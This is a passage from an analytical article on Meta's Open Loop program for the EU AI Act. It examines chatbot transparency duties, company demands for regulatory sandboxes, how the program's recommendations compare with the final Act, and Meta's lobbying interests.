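The "Deep Dive" assessed whether selected requirements on risk management and transparency were clear and feasible for the participating companies, according to Open Loop's program page. Fuelle also lists human oversight as a subject. The report suggests putting the requirements into practice through collaboration between stakeholders, ongoing monitoring and human oversight. It also sets out options for documenting how a company developed its system and recommends a "modular approach" to instructions on the system's outputs. This may mean separate instructions for different readers, such as a page on reading the marks for the doctor and the error rates for the risk manager. That is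 an inference, though it would fit the Forum's results.

The other report concerned Article 52 of the draft, which covered chatbots and other systems that interact with people, including those that were not high-risk. Providers had to design these systems so that people would know they were dealing with AI, unless this was obvious from the circumstances. *Transparent AI Disclosure Obligations* (2024) points out that the draft did not specify what a company should disclose, how or when. Open Loop studied how and when. The first report's overview of the program lists this part as an "EU Survey", and Fuelle mentions a report titled "Towards informed AI interactions". That report's recommendations include "user-centric notification systems" and more information about how AI systems reach decisions. The second recommendation goes beyond the basic duty in Article 52.

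Companies now have to answer the same questions in practice. The duty became Article 50 of the final AI Act and has applied since 2 August 2026, the date given in the European Commission's *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* (2026). The final wording, quoted in *AI-generated journalism*, is more specific about when the use of AI counts as obvious, which is when it would be obvious to someone who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". Rauer, a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, found the Commission's draft guidelines useful for lawyers but of limited practical value to others, partly because they rely on this abstract standard. He worried about smaller companies without in-house lawyers, the kind that made up most of the Forum.

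The guidelines are more specific about the notice itself. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), they accept text labels, spoken statements and visual cues, but not a clause in the terms and conditions, a vague reference to an "assistant" or a general banner saying that a website uses AI. The notice must appear at the point of interaction. One company's audit, described in *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), found that its chatbot already did enough because it had a name that referred to a well-known chatbot, a familiar AI icon and an opening message warning that AI can make mistakes. Such on-screen notices reach only the person using the chatbot. *AI Agents Under EU Law* notes that when an AI agent sends an email on someone's behalf, the recipient may not know that AI is involved.

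## Sandboxes, the advice to lawmakers and the response

The Forum's last activity was optional and covered regulatory sandboxes, which Article 53 of the draft allowed but did not require member states to set up. Participants said whether they could imagine using a sandbox and what it would need to offer to help them innovate. According to Andrade and Zarra, almost all were willing to join one. The first report does not give the number of answers, and companies that chose an extra task on sandboxes were probably keener on them than those that skipped it.

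### What companies wanted from a sandbox

The main attraction of sandboxes was the chance to test a system in real or nearly real conditions. Deeploy suggested "shadow running" for medical or financial technology, which usually means running a system alongside the existing process without acting on its output. Others wanted a regulator's help with compliance. The Newsroom, a Portuguese company that had already taken part in a sandbox, valued it as a way to test its own assumptions with regulators. Some also hoped that sandboxes would show lawmakers where the rules were too strict or too loose, though MLcube, an Italian company, did not think this was the main purpose of a sandbox.

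Participants also pointed to a problem in the draft that a sandbox might solve. A provider had to assess a system's risks and accuracy before selling it, but some risks and errors appear only once people use the system. Andrade and Zarra call this a "loophole", but it leaves the company stuck, since it can neither sell the system without the assessment nor finish the assessment without real use. A small supervised trial could provide that use before the system is sold. A hospital could run the tumour-marking system in the background for three months and compare its marks with the doctors' diagnoses. That would measure accuracy, but it would not show whether busy doctors come to trust the marks too much, because the doctors would not see them. To find that out, the hospital has to let the system influence the care of real patients, who then need protection.

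Participants said a sandbox must have four things. The first two were collaboration, so that companies and the regulator learn from each other, and transparency about what each side intends. They also wanted legal certainty, which for Translated meant "advance rulings", where the regulator answers a precise written question and has to stand by the answer. Finally, they wanted protection from enforcement. Credo AI argued that companies must be able to raise a concern without worrying that the regulator will later use it against them.

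All four conditions serve the company and the regulator. Andrade and Zarra mention concerns that a badly run sandbox could harm individuals and society, but the list omits consent and compensation for the people on whom a company tests its system. This is partly because the question asked what companies needed in order to innovate. Protection from enforcement is the condition most likely to set companies' interests against other people's. Companies will hide faults if they fear a fine, but removing that fear also gives them less reason to fix the faults.

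Open Loop returned to the subject in its sandbox report of April 2023. The short summary on its program page emphasises clear goals, technical expertise and transparency. Transparency was already on the Forum's list, but expertise is a useful addition, because a regulator that doesn't understand how a system works can't offer guidance or certainty. Experience in finance supports this point. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) cites a study of financial technology sandboxes in which the World Bank confirmed benefits but warned that extra administration and a lack of resources could outweigh them.

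### Nine recommendations become six

Andrade and Zarra end the first report with nine recommendations, which they call tentative. In their March 2023 article for Meta, they presented six.

| First report, November 2022 | Article for Meta, March 2023 |
|---|---|
| Revise the list of actors, or describe better how they interact (Article 3) | Kept |
| Give guidance on risks and risk assessment, especially to small firms (Article 9) | Kept, combined with guidance on data |
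| Give guidance, methods or metrics for data quality (Article 10) | Combined with guidance on risk |
| Revise "error free" and "complete" (Article 10) | Kept, with support for a "best effort" approach |
| Give guidance, templates or metrics for technical documentation (Article 11) | Kept, with a warning against too-detailed rules |
| Ensure enough qualified staff to check the documentation (Article 11) | Left out |
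| Distinguish between audiences for explanations (Articles 13 and 14) | Kept, combined with the next |
| Ensure enough qualified workers, particularly for human oversight (Article 14) | Kept, combined with the previous |
| Create the conditions for effective sandboxes (Article 53) | Kept, but only legal certainty and collaboration named |

Most of the shortening is harmless. The only recommendation left out entirely, on staff to check the documentation, would have made the law stricter in practice, because careless companies have little to fear if nobody reads what they file. Nothing shows that Meta dropped it for that reason, and a short article has to leave something out.

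The article also omits the first report's overall finding, that most of the tested provisions seemed clear and feasible to most participants. This omission is more serious, because a lawmaker who read only the article would have seen six problems and no sign that the companies found most of the text workable. Open Loop did publish the finding on its program page, and the article links to the full report.

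The credit for the recommendations changed too. In the first report, Andrade and Zarra write that "we tentatively formulate" them. The summary at the top of the March 2023 article credits the "Open Loop consortium", and the article later says "European businesses" identified them. The companies answered questions about the draft, and Andrade and Zarra drew the recommendations from those answers. Advice from 50 small European companies is likely to carry more weight in Brussels than advice from two Meta employees.

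### How much of the advice is in the final Act

Open Loop now claims on its program page that many of its key recommendations "were incorporated" into the 2024 Act. It names four areas: clearer definitions, guidance on implementation, risk-based obligations, and sandboxes. The Commission's draft already included the last two, and risk-based obligations are not among the nine recommendations.

The final AI Act matches the nine recommendations most closely on data. Article 10 requires data sets to be free of errors and complete only "to the best extent possible" and in view of the system's intended purpose. This removes the absolute standard that the companies had rejected. The article does not specify when a company may fall short of that standard, a question TGS Baltic had raised.

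Small companies also got something close to the template they had asked for. Article 11 lets them provide the information in Annex IV more simply, on a form that the Commission must draw up. Under Article 96, the Commission must also write guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and pay particular attention to small companies.

The Act changed less on roles. Article 3 replaces "user" with "deployer", but the doctor still has no role of her own. Lawmakers did not adopt the idea of "co-providers". Article 25 sets out when a deployer or distributor takes over the provider's duties, much as Article 28 of the draft did. It also adds the written agreement between a provider and its suppliers, but doesn't settle whether Aladin or Baloo is the provider of the biased hiring model.

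Article 9 still covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", the term that had troubled participants, but it now refers expressly to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This shifts providers' attention from causes, such as biased data, to the resulting harms, such as an applicant losing a job. The change fits Andrade and Zarra's complaint that companies thought too much about causes. The article also limits the duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, which should help companies such as LearnerShape that cannot know everything their customers will build.

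The draft already included what the recommendation on qualified staff called for. Article 59 of the draft required member states to give their authorities enough staff with expertise in AI, and Article 70 of the final Act repeats this, but no wording can guarantee that governments will pay for them.

The provisions on sandboxes changed the most. Each member state must now set up or join at least one. Under Article 57, a company in a sandbox receives guidance and, at the end, an exit report that it can use as evidence of compliance. If it keeps to the agreed plan and follows the guidance in good faith, the authorities cannot fine it for infringing the Act, though it remains liable for harm to others. This gives companies most of the protection from enforcement they wanted, but not binding advance rulings, although legal certainty is among the article's aims (text reproduced by the law firm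 Mishcon de Reya). The first report recommended that the conditions for sandboxes be set in implementing acts, which are detailed rules that the Commission adopts under a law. Article 58 provides for these, as the draft's Article 53 already did.

The final Act also gives providers a way around the problem that participants had described. Article 60 lets them test certain high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox, normally for up to six months, under a plan that an authority has approved. The people involved generally have to give informed consent, which the Forum's four conditions did not require. Genicot and Moraes (2025), in *Exploring the boundaries of AI regulatory sandboxes under the AI Act*, treat real-world testing as a separate instrument and see sandboxes mainly as a source of legal guidance. If they are right, sandboxes will offer less of the real-life testing that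 most attracted the Forum's participants.

Most of these provisions have yet to affect companies. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postpones the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It also extends the simplified documentation already available to small and medium-sized companies to slightly larger ones. The forecasts that companies made in the summer of 2022 will therefore go untested for more than five years. The Act of 2024 had given member states until 2 August 2026 to get their sandboxes running. A few months before that date, The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) reported that critics doubted whether the sandboxes would be effective.

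### Agreement is not influence

The dates suggest that lawmakers often reached the same conclusions as Open Loop independently. In March 2022, three months before the Forum opened, Eva Maydell drafted an opinion for the European Parliament's industry committee. She wanted stronger sandboxes for start-ups, "high but realistic" standards for data, more attention to responsibility along the value chain, and clearer guidelines for companies. She already held these views when she later observed the Open Loop program.

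In April 2022, Tudorache and the Parliament's other lead negotiator, Brando Benifei, presented their *Draft report on the proposal for a regulation* (2022). According to a European Parliament text on the report, error-free data should be a goal to pursue as far as possible and no longer a precise requirement, and most such clarifications respond to concerns from industry. Companies had evidently won this point before Open Loop asked them about it. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch, in *A Milestone in the AI Act negotiations*, welcomed the report's extra duties for "deployers", so that word also predates the Forum.

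The changes to sandboxes have other likely origins. A 2022 parliamentary briefing, *Artificial intelligence act and regulatory sandboxes*, records that academics and others had criticised the lack of liability protection for participants. A paper in the Dutch government's official publications proposed the exit report and pointed to a Spanish pilot as a source of lessons. Andrade and Zarra themselves credit real-world testing to the French and Czech presidencies of the Council of the European Union. Governments had to comment on the Council's second compromise text by 2 September 2022, two months before the first report came out.

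Open Loop may still have had some influence. Maydell and Tudorache knew of the program, and its partners Estonia and Malta had votes in the Council. A lawmaker who already wanted to soften the data rules could have used the answers of 53 organisations to persuade colleagues. No known legislative document cites Open Loop, though one may exist among the thousands of amendments, and lawmakers do not always name their sources. Open Loop's milder statement that the Act "reflects several priorities" in its reports is accurate, but the word "incorporated" implies a causal link that the evidence does not support.

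### Reception and Meta's interest

The program seems to have drawn little independent reaction. Whittaker (2022), in *EU AI Act*, summarised the first report for the law firm Burges Salmon and called lessons of this kind "highly relevant". The summary leaves out sandboxes but includes a finding that Meta's own article omits, that most provisions were clear and feasible. Whittaker does not assess the method.

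The praise came from participants. In *Bridging the gap between tech and policy innovation in Europe*, 2021.AI welcomed the program as a way to close the gap between lawmakers' understanding and the technology. Fuelle, who had spoken at the kickoff event, called the program "trailblazing" and reported that Open Loop had won a CogX award for its contributions to technology regulation. Both 2021.AI and Credo AI sell AI governance tools, and Fuelle's article ends by inviting readers to book a call about Credo AI's product. Their praise shows that they found the program worthwhile, perhaps partly as publicity.

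No academic or campaign group appears to have published a detailed critique of the AI Act program. The closest criticism is more general, such as Kimbell and Bailey's warning that prototyping can reinforce existing power. The lack of criticism is weak evidence of the program's quality. OpenAI launched ChatGPT the month the first report came out, and the debate soon turned to general-purpose models, which the 2021 draft had hardly addressed.

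Meta had a large stake in the Act. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) points out that AI is increasingly central to the company's business. In 2023, Meta sent member states a 134-page document that set its suggested wording beside the three institutions' versions and justified rewriting dozens of articles and sub-articles. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) also reports that Meta opposed rules on copyright in the Act and objected to environmental reporting for foundation models. The organisation campaigns against corporate lobbying, so its account is not neutral either, but it published the documents it had obtained. By 2025, Meta was among the technology industry's top lobbying spenders in Brussels, at €10 million a year, according to research reported in Kroet's *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*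 (2025). That year it also refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, as ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act* reports.

Open Loop's advice overlaps only partly with these positions. Realistic data standards and less prescriptive documentation rules would suit Meta, but also almost any other company that builds AI. None of the nine recommendations covers copyright or environmental reporting. Open Loop also called for more staff for regulators and separate explanations for different audiences, which would work against a company that wanted weak rules. Meta's interest probably affected who was asked, and which findings reached a wide audience, more than it affected the answers.

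In Open Loop's defence, two governments helped design the program, outside experts observed it, and Meta published the questions, the method and some of the limitations. Publication is the strongest of these points because it lets anyone compare the summary with the detailed results and notice, for example, that the companies were divided over the Parliament's wording on data. The governments' role is a weaker safeguard because Meta's employees still selected the quotations and wrote the conclusions, often without giving counts.

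### From the AI Act to simplification

Open Loop has since turned to the EU's digital laws as a whole. Between June and September 2025, it brought together more than 120 business leaders, lawyers, AI developers and governance experts for workshops in Copenhagen, Brussels, Munich, Paris, Warsaw and The Hague. They discussed how to simplify the rules, especially where the AI Act meets the EU's laws on data protection and electronic communications. Open Loop (2025) presents the results as a "Regulatory Iceberg" with three layers: conflicts between laws, fragmented institutions, and a regulatory culture that it says holds back innovation.

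Workshop participants described problems and brainstormed solutions, whereas the Forum worked through particular articles. The workshops also met under Chatham House rules, which let people repeat what was said but not who said it. This may have made participants more candid, but outsiders cannot tell which proposals came from companies that stood to gain from them. The first report, by contrast, names Credo AI as the company that asked for protection from enforcement.

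Open Loop also says that the Commission's simplification package of November 2025, which produced the Digital Omnibus on AI, is necessary but insufficient. It wants regulators to give up what it calls a "zero-risk" approach to enforcement. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl call the package an attack on digital rights and claim that it largely results from lobbying by big technology companies.
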